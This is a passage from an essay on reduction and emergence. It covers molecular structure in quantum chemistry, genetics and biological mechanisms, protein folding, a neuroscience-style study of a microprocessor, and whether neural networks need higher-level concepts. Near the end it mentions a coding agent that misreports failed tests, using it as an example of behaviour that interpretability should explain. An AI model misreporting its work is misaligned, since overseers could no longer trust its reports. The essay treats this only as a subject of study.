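an equal mixture with no handedness at all. The physicist Friedrich Hund pointed this out in 1927, and it is the same difficulty that Anderson described for ammonia. Hund's own answer was that a molecule that starts out left-handed may take an extremely long time to turn into a right-handed one. Such a molecule isn't in a stationary state, but nobody would live long enough to notice.

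Identical nuclei cause a further difficulty. A chemist can say how far the oxygen in ethanol is from the hydrogen attached to it. But the six hydrogen nuclei are interchangeable in the exact wavefunction, so the oxygen-hydrogen distance calculated from it is an average over all six, including the ones at the far end of the molecule.

### Putting the structure in by hand

Chemists normally avoid these problems by using the *Born-Oppenheimer approximation*, which Max Born and Robert Oppenheimer introduced in 1927. It relies on nuclei being much heavier than electrons. Even a proton, the lightest nucleus, has 1,836 times the mass of an electron. The modern version goes like this:

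1. Hold the nuclei still at some chosen positions R and solve the equation for the electrons alone. This gives an energy E(R).
2. Repeat this for many other positions. The energies form a landscape, the *potential energy surface*.
3. Let the nuclei move again, as quantum particles, on this surface.

Each valley in the landscape is a stable structure. Ethanol and dimethyl ether are two valleys in the same landscape, and the lowest pass between them is the easiest route from one to the other.

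Critics say that this method puts the structure in by hand. Lombardi and colleagues quote Hendry's complaint that such models "simply assume the facts about molecular structure that ought to be explained". He could mean that chemists choose which positions to try. They do, and they usually start near a structure they already expect, because the full energy landscape is far too large to compute. But the position of the energy minimum comes from the calculation, not from their expectations. If a chemist starts with the carbons slightly too far apart, the calculated energy falls as the carbons move closer.

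One could also object to giving the nuclei definite positions at all. The first step treats them as both exactly located and motionless, which Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids. Lombardi and colleagues, drawing on the chemists Brian Sutcliffe and Guy Woolley, deny that this is simply what happens as nuclei become infinitely heavy. As the masses grow without limit, T_N disappears, but the positions of the nuclei remain quantum quantities. The remaining Hamiltonian has no bound states, so it describes no stable molecules and yields no landscape. Getting the landscape takes a separate step, in which we replace the quantum positions with fixed numbers. Physicists often treat light as infinitely fast, which is false but harmless, because they can restate it as the true assumption that everything else is moving slowly. Lombardi and colleagues see no similar restatement for fixed nuclei.

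Huggett, Ladyman and Thébault (2024), in *On the Quantum Theory of Molecules*, defend the approximation. They regard the fixed nuclei as a formal device for building the molecule's wavefunction, which respects the uncertainty principle. Lombardi and colleagues accept that the final wavefunction does so, but say their main argument against reduction has always been the symmetry problem, which arises from the exact Hamiltonian and so does not depend on the approximation.

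The approximation therefore matters much less to the debate than one would expect from the number of papers about it. If chemists use a classical picture to simplify a calculation, that is a fact about their method, and there may be other ways to derive the same structure.

### Hendry's case for strong emergence

Hendry goes further than most critics of reduction and argues that molecular structure is strongly emergent. *The strong emergence of molecular structure* (Seifert, 2020) reconstructs his argument, which depends on a distinction between two Hamiltonians. The *resultant* Hamiltonian is the full expression above, which contains only masses, charges and physical forces. Chemists use a *configurational* Hamiltonian, which has a particular structure built in.

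1. If the basic laws alone determined how a molecule behaves, its resultant Hamiltonian would describe that behaviour.
2. The resultant Hamiltonian does not distinguish between isomers, and it has symmetries that real molecules lack.
3. So molecules behave differently from how they would behave if the basic laws alone determined what they do.
4. A system of which this is true exhibits *downward causation*, in which the whole affects its own parts.

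On Hendry's view, the structure of an ethanol molecule constrains how its electrons and nuclei move. He says that better mathematics would not recover structures from the Schrödinger equation because "they are not there to begin with". He therefore rejects the principle, central to Kim's exclusion argument, that physical effects always have sufficient physical causes. If he is right, ordinary chemistry contains the emergent behaviour for which Chalmers found no compelling evidence.

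Seifert's most damaging objection is that Hendry's evidence against reduction would also count against supervenience, which he accepts. Supervenience means that molecules cannot differ chemically without differing in some quantum-mechanical respect. Ethanol and dimethyl ether differ chemically but have the same resultant Hamiltonian. If this Hamiltonian is the whole quantum description, supervenience fails along with reduction. Hendry could save supervenience by counting the configurational Hamiltonians as part of the quantum description, but they contain the structure, so the structure would then exist at the quantum level after all.

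He might reply that supervenience concerns the states of molecules, not their Hamiltonians. Ethanol and dimethyl ether have different wavefunctions, so they differ quantum mechanically. This reply seems correct, but it undermines his second premise. If the difference between isomers lies in their states, then the fact that they share a Hamiltonian doesn't show that anything is missing from quantum mechanics.

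Seifert also finds it unclear how the assumption of fixed nuclei supports strong emergence. Hendry might mean that the assumption cannot be derived from quantum mechanics, that it comes from chemistry, or that it is ad hoc. She argues that the assumption does not obviously come from chemistry, since nuclei and their positions are physical concepts. Whether it can be derived from quantum mechanics depends on how we interpret quantum states that mix several structures, and Hendry has not said how he interprets them.

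Downward causation also has a timing problem. If a molecule's structure depends on its quantum state at a given moment, the structure cannot also produce that state at that moment. Seifert concludes that Hendry can only mean that the structure at one moment affects the electrons and nuclei slightly later. She argues that even this is untenable on some accounts of causation.

### Is it just the measurement problem?

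Franklin and Seifert, in *The Problem of Molecular Structure Just Is The Measurement Problem*, argue that chemistry has no special difficulty here. The measurement problem is a general puzzle about quantum mechanics, and they use the philosopher Tim Maudlin's version of it, in which three plausible claims cannot all be true:

- The wavefunction is a complete description of a physical system.
- It always changes in the way the Schrödinger equation describes.
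- Measurements have definite outcomes.

The equation allows *superpositions*, states that combine several alternatives, such as L and R above. If a measuring device interacts with a system in a superposition, the equation implies that the device ends up in a superposition too. But devices always show one result. The same conflict arises for a molecule whose ground state combines the left-handed and right-handed forms, but which chemists always find in one form or the other.

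Every solution gives up one of the claims. In the many-worlds interpretation, all the outcomes happen, each in its own branch of the universe. Bohm's theory adds particles with definite positions to the wavefunction. Collapse theories change the equation so that superpositions sometimes reduce to a single alternative. Franklin and Seifert argue that any of these would also explain definite molecular structures, and that none of them requires structure to act downwards on electrons.

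Their argument implies that, on the many-worlds interpretation, an isolated molecule generally has no definite structure. It acquires one when it interacts with its surroundings, which separates the branches within a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). Hendry complained that the structure of an isolated molecule is not derived from quantum mechanics, but on this view there is often no such structure to derive.

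In *Is the problem of molecular structure just the quantum measurement problem?*, Fortin and Lombardi (2021) reply that this is too optimistic, because solving the measurement problem would be relevant but not enough. Their later paper with colleagues gives two reasons. One is that explaining why a molecule is left-handed doesn't explain where its nuclei are, since many arrangements are left-handed. The other concerns isomers. If the ground state is symmetric because it combines every possible arrangement with equal weight, experiments should find all of them equally often, but chemists find only a few.

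The point about isomers goes too far. Symmetry requires equal weights only for arrangements that can be turned into each other by a rotation, a reflection or a swap of identical nuclei. The left- and right-handed forms of a molecule are related in this way, but ethanol and dimethyl ether are not, because none of these operations moves an oxygen atom from the end of a chain to the middle. Ethanol's energy is lower by about 50 kilojoules per mole, so we should expect the ground state to be almost entirely ethanol. This also counts against Franklin and Seifert's suggestion that the ground state is a superposition of all the isomers.

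Dimethyl ether is then a different state of the same particles. It could in principle turn into ethanol, but the energy barrier is so high that it doesn't. Franklin and Seifert themselves say that a molecule which starts as one isomer will keep its structure indefinitely. To explain why a particular flask contains dimethyl ether, we need to know how somebody made it. Physicists likewise need to know a planet's history to explain why it is in its particular orbit, and nobody takes this to show that orbits are strongly emergent.

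Handedness remains a difficulty. Hendry objects that we cannot explain it by appealing to a molecule's surroundings, because the surroundings consist of more molecules with equally symmetric Hamiltonians. Lombardi and her colleagues have shown how particular asymmetric surroundings, such as polarised light, could give a molecule a definite handedness, but this leaves the asymmetry of the surroundings unexplained. Physicists have the same trouble explaining why a pointer on a dial has a definite position, so it would be strange to treat the difficulty as evidence that chemistry in particular is autonomous.

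### Deriving a triangle

Until recently both sides argued mostly about what a calculation without the Born-Oppenheimer approximation would show. Chemists have now done some of these calculations for very small molecules.

The ion D₃⁺ consists of three nuclei of heavy hydrogen and two electrons. Under the Born-Oppenheimer approximation, it is an equilateral triangle. In 2004 the chemists Mauricio Cafiero and Ludwik Adamowicz tried to find the shape of such ions from the full wavefunction by calculating the average distance between nuclei. In an equilateral triangle all three distances are the same. In a straight line one distance is twice as long as the others, but because the nuclei are interchangeable, the *average* distance is still the same for every pair, so the averages do not distinguish a triangle from a line. Cafiero and Adamowicz could confirm the triangle only for an ion made of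 three different isotopes of hydrogen, whose nuclei are distinguishable. *Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Molecular Structure Theory* (Mátyus, 2018) reports a similar calculation for an ion with two protons and one heavy hydrogen nucleus, in which the most likely angle between nuclei was about 60 degrees, as in an equilateral triangle.

Lang, Cezar and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum Definition of Molecular Structure*, solved the problem for D₃⁺ by looking at whole arrangements instead of averages. They randomly sampled arrangements of all five particles from a wavefunction computed without the approximation, in a run of three million steps. They kept every hundredth arrangement, rotated these 30,000 snapshots to align them as closely as possible, and used a clustering algorithm to find the most typical one. Its three nuclei formed an almost perfect equilateral triangle with sides of 1.69 bohr, a unit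 of about 0.05 nanometres. The approximation gives 1.65 bohr, and the small difference may come from the vibration of the nuclei, which the full calculation includes.

A perfectly symmetric wavefunction can still contain a shape, because the shape consists of correlations between the positions of the nuclei. Each nucleus, taken alone, is equally likely to be in any direction from the centre, but wherever two of them are, the third is usually at the remaining corner of the triangle.

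Scerri (2024), in *The Born-Oppenheimer approximation and its role in the reduction of chemistry*, cites this result against the claim that chemists must assume structure rather than derive it from quantum mechanics. Scerri himself had argued in the 1990s that chemistry did not reduce to quantum mechanics in Nagel's sense, because the methods for solving the equations relied on experimental data. His article appeared in *Foundations of Chemistry* in 2025, and Woolley published a comment on it there the same year. Woolley had argued for decades that structure is a classical concept that chemists add to quantum mechanics. He and Sutcliffe wrote in 2015 that chemists can extract a structure from the theory if they have a good idea of what they are looking for, but would be unlikely to guess that it was there.

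Lang and colleagues found the triangle without fixing any nuclei, which refutes the strong version of that position but leaves much of the weaker version defensible. They could find a structure only after deciding what would count as one, namely a compact group of similar, highly probable arrangements, ignoring rotations and swaps. D₃⁺ is also an especially easy case, because it has no isomers and no handedness. Lang and colleagues say the existence of molecules with only one handedness is still an open problem. Ethanol has 35 particles, compared with five in D₃⁺, so its wavefunction depends on 105 coordinates.

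### Where a molecule begins

Critics of the approximation also ask how we know that treating nuclei as infinitely heavy does no harm. Peverati (2026), in *Where does a molecule begin?*, tested this where the approximation should be least accurate. He studied systems of two identical positive particles and one electron, varying the mass M of the positive particles. At M = 1,836 electron masses, the system is an ordinary hydrogen molecular ion. If M is small, the system has a ground state but no other bound states, so it cannot rotate or vibrate as a molecule does. As M increases, further energy levels appear one at a time, each at an exact threshold value of M.

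| Level | Threshold mass, exact calculation | Threshold mass, with the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| First rotation | 4.208 | 5.54 |
| First vibration | 9.526 | 11.08 |
| Second vibration | 29.64 | 31.17 |
| Fourth vibration | 98.27 | 99.80 |

With the approximation, the levels appear in the right order, but at masses that are too high by 1.2 to 1.6 electron masses for all 23 levels Peverati computed. An error of that size matters a lot at a mass of 4 and very little at a mass of 98. Peverati derived the error from theory without fitting any parameters. He wrote down predictions for 18 of the 23 levels before calculating the exact thresholds, and all 18 fell within the margins he had set. When the two nuclei had different masses, the theory still accounted for more than 90% of the error, but all seven predictions fell outside their margins.

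Because the two nuclei are identical, the level at the lowest threshold, 4.208, belongs to a separate species with a different arrangement of nuclear spins. It is the ground state of that species, and an isolated molecule cannot change from one species to the other. In both species the first true excitation is a vibration.

The ground state itself changes gradually, over a range of masses from about 0.5 to 95, from something like an atom with a loosely attached particle into something like a molecule with a definite bond length. Peverati shows that no sharp change is possible at any finite mass. The same Hamiltonian gives both the sharp thresholds and this gradual change, and no new law comes in at any mass. This differs from the way some people picture emergence, as the moment when a new kind of thing appears and new laws take over. These systems have a bond length but no shape, so they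 don't help with handedness. They do show that the error in the approximation can be calculated and is tiny for real nuclei.

### If structure is derivable, what is left of emergence?

McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, would say that emergence keeps nearly all its importance even if molecular structure can be reduced to quantum mechanics. He defines an emergent property as one that a whole system has and its parts do not. Diamond is hard and transparent and graphite is soft and black, though both consist of carbon atoms, which have none of these properties individually. Many people also associate emergence with irreducibility or unpredictability, but McKenzie says nobody has shown that either is necessary or sufficient for novelty. He finds the arguments that molecular structure is irreducible weak, but still regards emergence as central to chemistry.

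Hendry's argument conflates whether a molecule has properties that its parts lack with whether those properties can be derived from quantum mechanics. A molecule has a shape and a single nucleus does not, whether or not anyone can derive the shape. But this kind of novelty is very common. A heap of sand can weigh a tonne although no grain does, and we don't need a science of heaps. To show that chemistry needs the concept of structure, we have to show that the concept helps explain or predict something.

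Molecular structure clearly helps chemists predict and explain how substances behave. In 1874 the chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff used it to predict the existence of mirror-image molecules, half a century before anyone had a quantum theory of molecules. A chemist who sees an oxygen with a hydrogen attached at the end of a carbon chain knows roughly how the substance will react, because similar alcohols react that way. Often only one mirror-image form of a drug molecule has a biological effect, because the proteins in the body are themselves handed. The drug's full wavefunction would add little to that explanation.

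The concept of molecular structure also guided the lower-level research. The philosopher Hasok Chang argues that quantum chemists have relied on older chemical knowledge from the beginning, and that Linus Pauling, a founder of the field, saw quantum chemistry as a continuation of nineteenth-century structural chemistry. Lang and colleagues also needed a definition of structure before they could search for one. This supports the mildest conclusion about higher-level concepts, that they should guide the search for mechanisms, and fits Anderson's point about the order of discovery.

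Chemistry gives much less support to the idea that higher-level concepts should replace lower-level ones. Chemists routinely use structural formulas, but they also compute potential energy surfaces to find new molecules and reactions. They need the quantum description most where a fixed structure is a poor guide, as with ammonia, whose nitrogen atom keeps passing through the plane of its three hydrogens. When a molecule absorbs light, it can reach a point where two energy surfaces meet. There the motions of the electrons and nuclei become entangled, so chemists have to follow both to predict what the molecule will turn into.

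## Case evidence from biology: genes, mechanisms and a microprocessor

Geneticists studied genes for half a century without knowing what they were made of. The Philosophers' Magazine recounts that Thomas Hunt Morgan, who showed that genes lie along chromosomes, said in his Nobel lecture that his colleagues did not agree on whether genes were real or fictitious, and that the answer made no difference to their experiments. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, and biologists soon had a chemical account of heredity. Philosophers still disagree about whether the older theory reduces to this chemical account.

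### Why genes are inherited independently

Most animals carry their chromosomes in pairs, and each egg or sperm receives one member of every pair. Suppose a fly has two versions of one gene, A and a, and two versions of another, B and b. If the two genes are on different pairs of chromosomes, an egg is equally likely to contain AB, Ab, aB or ab. This is Mendel's law of independent assortment.

The law fails for genes that are close together on the same chromosome. If A and B are on one chromosome and a and b on its partner, they usually stay together, but paired chromosomes can swap segments before they separate. If a fraction r of the eggs contains a new combination, the proportions are

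AB and ab: (1 − r)/2 each; Ab and aB: r/2 each.

With r = 0.1, this gives 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%. For genes far apart on the chromosome, r is close to 1/2, so all four combinations are about equally common again.

In *1953 and all That*, Kitcher (1984) argued that the behaviour of chromosomes explains this pattern completely. Chromosomes line up in pairs, swap segments and separate, and the way one pair separates has no effect on the others. Any process of pairing and separation gives the same proportions, whatever the materials and forces. If you take one shoe at random from each of two pairs, the four combinations of left and right are equally likely, whether the shoes are leather or rubber. Kitcher held that a derivation from the chemistry of chromosomes would only obscure this with irrelevant detail.

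Kitcher expected the objection that the molecular detail is a problem only because human brains are limited. He answered that even a far more intelligent being would lose something by using only molecular terms. Processes of pairing and separation have no molecular feature in common, so the being could not say that the proportions arise because the process is of this kind. The argument resembles Putnam's about the peg, but Kitcher applies it to an explanation that scientists actually use.

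Like Putnam's explanation, Kitcher's works only where the details make no difference. In a footnote, Kitcher himself mentions a gene variant in house mice, the t-allele, which gets into 95% of the sperm of males that carry a single copy. The pairing and separation of chromosomes alone would put it in 50%. To explain the difference, biologists have to find out what the variant does to sperm.

In *Why the Anti-Reductionist Consensus Won't Survive* (1990), the philosopher Kenneth Waters made a related objection, arguing that molecular biology does improve on the classical account of how chromosomes swap segments. In some fungi, the spores from a single cell stay together in a sac, so geneticists can count them. Two versions of a gene should appear in equal numbers, but occasionally the ratio is three to one. Swapping segments alone cannot produce this ratio. The molecular explanation is that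 strands of DNA from the two chromosomes pair up during the swap, and where they don't match, the cell repairs one to match the other.

### Which stretches of DNA are genes

Reducing classical genetics in Nagel's sense requires a bridge law of the form "x is a gene if and only if x is M", where M is a molecular description. Kitcher argued that there is no such law. Genes have no standard length, and we can't define them as the stretches of DNA that a cell copies into RNA to make a protein, because some genes only regulate others. In the bacterium *E. coli*, for example, one stretch of DNA is a site where a protein attaches and switches off the genes next to it. A list of every gene that has ever existed wouldn't work as M either, because a law of genetics should also apply to genes that might have arisen but didn't.

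Genes and traits do not match up one to one either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* quotes the philosopher Alex Rosenberg's example of red eyes in fruit flies. The pigment depends on many stretches of DNA, through pathways that branch and partly duplicate each other. One stretch can also affect several traits. For example, the variant that causes sickle-cell anaemia protects against malaria. Cells can also make several proteins from a single stretch by cutting and joining its RNA copy in different ways.

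Waters has a good answer to much of this. When Morgan's group crossed red-eyed female flies with purple-eyed males, all the offspring had red eyes because they had inherited one normal and one "purple" version of a gene, and one normal version is enough for red eyes. This explanation requires only that a *difference* in the gene causes a difference in eye colour among flies with otherwise similar genes and surroundings, so it doesn't depend on how flies make pigment. Molecular biologists have routinely traced such differences to differences in DNA sequence. A geneticist can therefore give a molecular account of the purple-eye gene without a molecular definition of genes in general, much as Kim proposed to reduce pain one species at a time.

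Kitcher accepted that some molecular explanations work very well. In sickle-cell anaemia, a change to one base (a chemical "letter" of DNA) changes one amino acid in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. When the altered molecules release their oxygen, they join into long fibres that stiffen the red blood cells, which then block narrow vessels. But Kitcher considered this case unusual, because red blood cells contain little besides haemoglobin.

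A more typical case is a mutation that deforms a limb. The mutation alters a protein, which changes the shape of some cells in the embryo, so cells that normally touch are too far apart. A chemical signal fails to cross the gap, certain genes stay switched off, and the limb grows wrongly. The explanation starts with molecules, moves up to the shape of the tissue, and returns to the genes.

### Whose limits?

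Rosenberg (1997), in *Reductionism Redux*, replies that the gap between the cells is an arrangement of molecules and can do nothing that the molecules don't do. If we find "the cells were too far apart" a better explanation, he takes that to be a fact about us, and he concludes that biology's autonomy is defensible only as a claim about biologists' "interests and limits". According to *Reduction and instrumentalism in genetics* (1992), he had already made the same complaint about Kitcher's argument.

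Rosenberg's best evidence is a gene called *eyeless*. Walter Gehring's team switched it on in parts of fruit flies where it is normally inactive, and eyes grew on the flies' wings, legs and antennae. Cells in these eyes responded to light. The corresponding gene from a mouse had the same effect in flies. Gehring estimated that *eyeless* controls about 2,500 other genes, directly or indirectly. Rosenberg thought this suggested that biologists might eventually compute an embryo's development from its molecules alone.

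The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. One gene was enough because the fly's cells already contained everything else they needed to build an eye. Gehring's team could produce an eye without being able to derive one, so using a cause requires much less understanding than carrying out a reduction.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rosenberg, in *Reductionism in a Historical Science*, notes that antireductionists also accept that the physical and chemical facts fix all the biological ones, so neither side defends strong emergence. A being that could track every molecule could presumably also notice that chromosomes pair and separate, and that anything else that did so would give the same proportions. It would then have the concept that Kitcher says is indispensable, and would have reached it from the molecular facts, as Rosenberg says is possible.

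Waters (2008) rejects both positions in *Beyond Theoretical Reduction and Layer-Cake Antireduction* and argues that DNA mattered to genetics mainly as a tool. The work on *eyeless* fits this view. Like Morgan's team, Gehring's team changed a gene and looked for a change in the fly, but they could now choose which gene to switch on and where.

### What chemistry leaves open

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *Life's Irreducible Structure* (1968) that no machine is reducible to physics and chemistry. A watch is a watch because of the shape and arrangement of its parts. The laws of physics and chemistry do not determine these, since the metal would obey the same laws if it were a lump.

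Polanyi extended this to DNA. The chemical bonds along its backbone hold whatever the order of the bases. If chemistry forced the bases into one order, as it forces the atoms of a crystal into a repeating pattern, DNA could not carry a message. A stretch of 1,000 bases has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰²) possible orders, and a cell can copy practically any of them. McKenzie uses Polanyi's comparison with literature, in which someone can know the vocabulary and grammar of French and still know nothing about its literary genres.

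Polanyi was right that the laws of chemistry don't determine the order of the bases, but laws alone never determine an arrangement, as the example of ethanol and dimethyl ether showed. A reduction also uses the state of the system, and a full chemical description of a cell includes the order of the bases in its DNA. Given that order and the chemistry of the rest of the cell, biologists can often work out which protein the cell will make.

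He could reply that we still have to explain how the order arose. A watchmaker explains the order in a watch, and copying, random errors and natural selection, which are all physical processes, explain it in DNA. This leaves Polanyi with the narrower claim that we cannot explain the arrangement from the laws and the present state alone, because the explanation lies in the past.

### What a trait is for

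A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The philosopher Larry Wright defined a trait's function by its history, as the effect that explains why the trait is there. In biology, that is the effect natural selection favoured. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and the noise played no part in that.

Rosenberg contrasts this with Robert Cummins's account, on which a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the whole system. Cummins's account requires only the system's present state, and biologists use it to explain how an embryo divides into segments. Because function in Wright's sense depends on a part's history, two hearts could match molecule for molecule and still differ in function if one had evolved and the other had come together by accident. Kitcher imagines atoms in space that happen to assemble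 into the structure of a fruit-fly gene, and doubts whether the result would be a gene. A chemist could not settle this by examining only its present state.

An organ's selected function does not supervene on its present state, but it could supervene on the present and the past together.

A heart's selected function explains why hearts exist and gives a standard by which a heart can fail. A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we call it defective. On a simple version of Cummins's account, it has lost the function along with the ability. Knowing the selected function wouldn't help anyone who already knew a heart's exact state to predict its next beat, since an identical heart that arose by accident would pump just as well. Training might provide a similar standard for failure in a neural network.

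Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, adds that selection favours structures only for their effects, so different structures with the same effect can all survive. The hereditary material is DNA in most organisms and RNA in some viruses. Prions, the proteins that cause mad cow disease, pass on their shape without either. He expects every rule linking a function to a structure to have exceptions eventually. But he thinks this also creates a problem for defenders of autonomy, much like Kim's dilemma about pain, because there may be no laws about things that share only a function. Biologists would then need explanations that don't rely on laws.

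### Explanations that span several levels

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000) that biologists mostly explain a phenomenon by describing its *mechanism*, meaning parts organised so that their activities together produce the phenomenon. Craver's main example in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) is spatial memory. As a mouse learns its way around a maze, a part of its brain called the hippocampus forms a map. Connections between neurons in the hippocampus grow stronger, and this depends on molecules called NMDA receptors, which let calcium into the cells.

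In Povich and Craver's *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, one thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a working part of it. The receptor is at a lower level than the hippocampus, but it makes no sense to ask whether a hippocampus is at a higher or lower level than a horse. Researchers can show that something is a working part by intervening in both directions. If they block the receptors, the animal learns less well, and if they make the animal learn, the connections change. Passing this test is sufficient but not necessary, since the walls around an engine's pistons matter even though they don't change as the engine runs.

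On this account, no level has priority. If we describe only the mouse, we leave out how it remembers, and if we describe only the receptors, we leave out what they contribute to. How much detail to include is a factual question. When a nerve impulse makes a neuron release a chemical signal, the voltage across the cell's membrane matters, and the exact positions of the charged particles that produce it matter only through their effect on that voltage.

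I think this describes biology better than either Kitcher's or Rosenberg's position, and it fits Kitcher's deformed limb particularly well. But it works best for systems that have separable working parts. Povich and Craver use the economist Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers to explain why we should expect such parts. Tempus has to assemble each watch in one go and loses all her work whenever someone interrupts her. Hora builds small stable units first, so she loses only the unit she is working on. Simon concluded that evolved complex systems will usually consist of units within units. Povich and Craver admit that some systems, such as a regular network of simple nodes, have no such units between the whole and its smallest parts.

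### Predicting how proteins fold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen used chemicals to unfold an enzyme. When he removed them, the enzyme regained its shape and activity. The order of the amino acids and ordinary physical forces were enough to determine its shape, at least for that protein. Some proteins need others to help them fold, and a prion can have the same sequence as a harmless protein but a different shape.

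If the sequence largely determines the shape, we should be able to derive the shape from the sequence, but the number of possible shapes makes this difficult. Even if each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built computer to simulate the folding of twelve small proteins from the forces between their atoms, but this method was far too slow for most proteins.

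The method that succeeded on a large scale, AlphaFold 2, predicts protein shapes without deriving them. DeepMind presented it in 2020. It is a neural network trained on protein structures that experimenters had already worked out, and it also compares versions of a protein from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, because a mismatch would spoil the shape. The network can therefore use the protein's evolutionary history as evidence about its shape. In an international test that year, its predictions for about two-thirds of the proteins were close to laboratory accuracy.

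Protein folding is a counterexample to the argument that we need higher-level concepts to predict what we can't derive in practice. AlphaFold's designers used ideas from biology, but the network learned most of what it needed from data, and nobody had to find a short theory of folding first. AlphaFold predicts the final shape but not the steps by which the chain reaches it, which a theory might explain.

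### A microprocessor as a test subject

In all these cases biologists lacked some of the facts. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked what would happen if they had all the facts. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502, versions of which ran the Apple I and Atari's early games console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the circuits through a microscope and reconstructed how all 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) were connected. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and could record every transistor at every moment.

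They knew a good answer would explain how the chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out on numbers held in small stores called registers. The unit that does the arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Neuroscientists often study what a part of the brain does by seeing what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording imitated this by forcing the microprocessor's transistors to stay on, one at a time, and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. (These published figures add up to one more than the total number of transistors.) The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which any game can use, so it would be a mistake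 to label those necessary only for Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors". They might well be necessary for a fourth game.

The other methods also found patterns, some of them very like those in real brains:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" | All the transistors are physically of one type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | A few strong matches | The five examples shown do not directly control brightness |
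| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs looked almost independent, but the group did not | The interactions are simple |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those of brain regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences, such as registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall the method missed the influence in the other direction |
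| Summarising all activity as six patterns | Matches with the chip's clock and with its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

None of these results provided the explanation in terms of instructions, registers and adders. More data could not have helped, since Jonas and Kording already had all of it. Their interventions were also more precise than any in a living brain, but they showed only whether a game needed a transistor, not what the transistor did. Starting a game involves many operations at once, so a failure to start could have come from any of them. Jonas and Kording think the experiments would have revealed more if they had controlled the program and made the chip repeat a single operation, such as an addition. They also wanted methods for finding units within units. Above all, they lacked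 a hypothesis. They say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

The explanation Jonas and Kording were looking for is itself in terms of parts, at several levels from registers down to transistors, so their failure is not evidence against explaining a system by its parts. They tried to get from the lowest level to the others by applying general-purpose statistics and breaking parts of the chip, and that method failed. They had the complete wiring diagram, in which an engineer who knows what an adder looks like can find one. They acknowledge that a brain differs from a chip in many ways, though most of the differences should have made the chip easier to explain.

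## Arguments for and against treating neural networks in the same way

Like Jonas and Kording with their microprocessor, researchers who study neural networks can read every number in the system, but this doesn't tell them how it works. They also have no engineers to ask, since nobody designed the circuits that training produces. The second premise of the argument for AI safety having its own concepts is that a network's behaviour relates to its weights and activations as chemistry relates to physics, or biology to chemistry.

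### Models as complex systems

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott defend the comparison in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They point to how other sciences treat systems with huge numbers of weakly connected parts. Meteorologists don't follow each molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott see large neural networks as systems of the same type, so they expect attempts to explain them circuit by circuit to fail.

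Their most concrete argument is about length. A large model's weights fill terabytes, but an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, or a paragraph, so it would have to be around a billion times shorter than the weights. If that were possible, they say, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They also think a short explanation will leave out unusual cases. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers, and these are often the situations in which it does something dangerous.

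They also list disappointing results. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, but the maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to quite different ones when researchers tried other texts. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing a circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model, but the circuit explained less when they slightly changed the task's format. DeepMind had also just cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, a way of splitting activations into features, after a simpler method did better at detecting harmful requests.

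The argument about length assumes that we want one explanation of everything the model does. Much of a model's file presumably stores facts, such as the capitals of countries. We can explain how the model works without listing these, just as we can explain how a library catalogue works without listing the books. And to explain why a coding agent misreports failed tests, we need to cover only that behaviour.

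The point about unusual cases is valid, but it counts at least as much against higher-level concepts. "This agent is honest" leaves out far more than a description of a circuit does. Looking inside a network can also reveal unusual cases that ordinary tests miss. *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kästner and Crook, gives the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If you stick a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made it easy to predict the effect of other labels.

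Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to work from the top down, and recommend *representation engineering*, a method that Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue for this approach by noting that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, perhaps partly because other layers compensate. That suggests a layer is often the wrong unit of explanation, but it doesn't show that the parts are unimportant. Many of the microprocessor's transistors were also dispensable one at a time, even though the chip worked by means of its transistors.

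Representation engineering also works on activations, and the patterns it looks for are features. So Hendrycks and Hiscott want a coarser description of the inside of the network, not a study of behaviour alone. Researchers find this description by starting from a concept they already have.

### When the lower level changes

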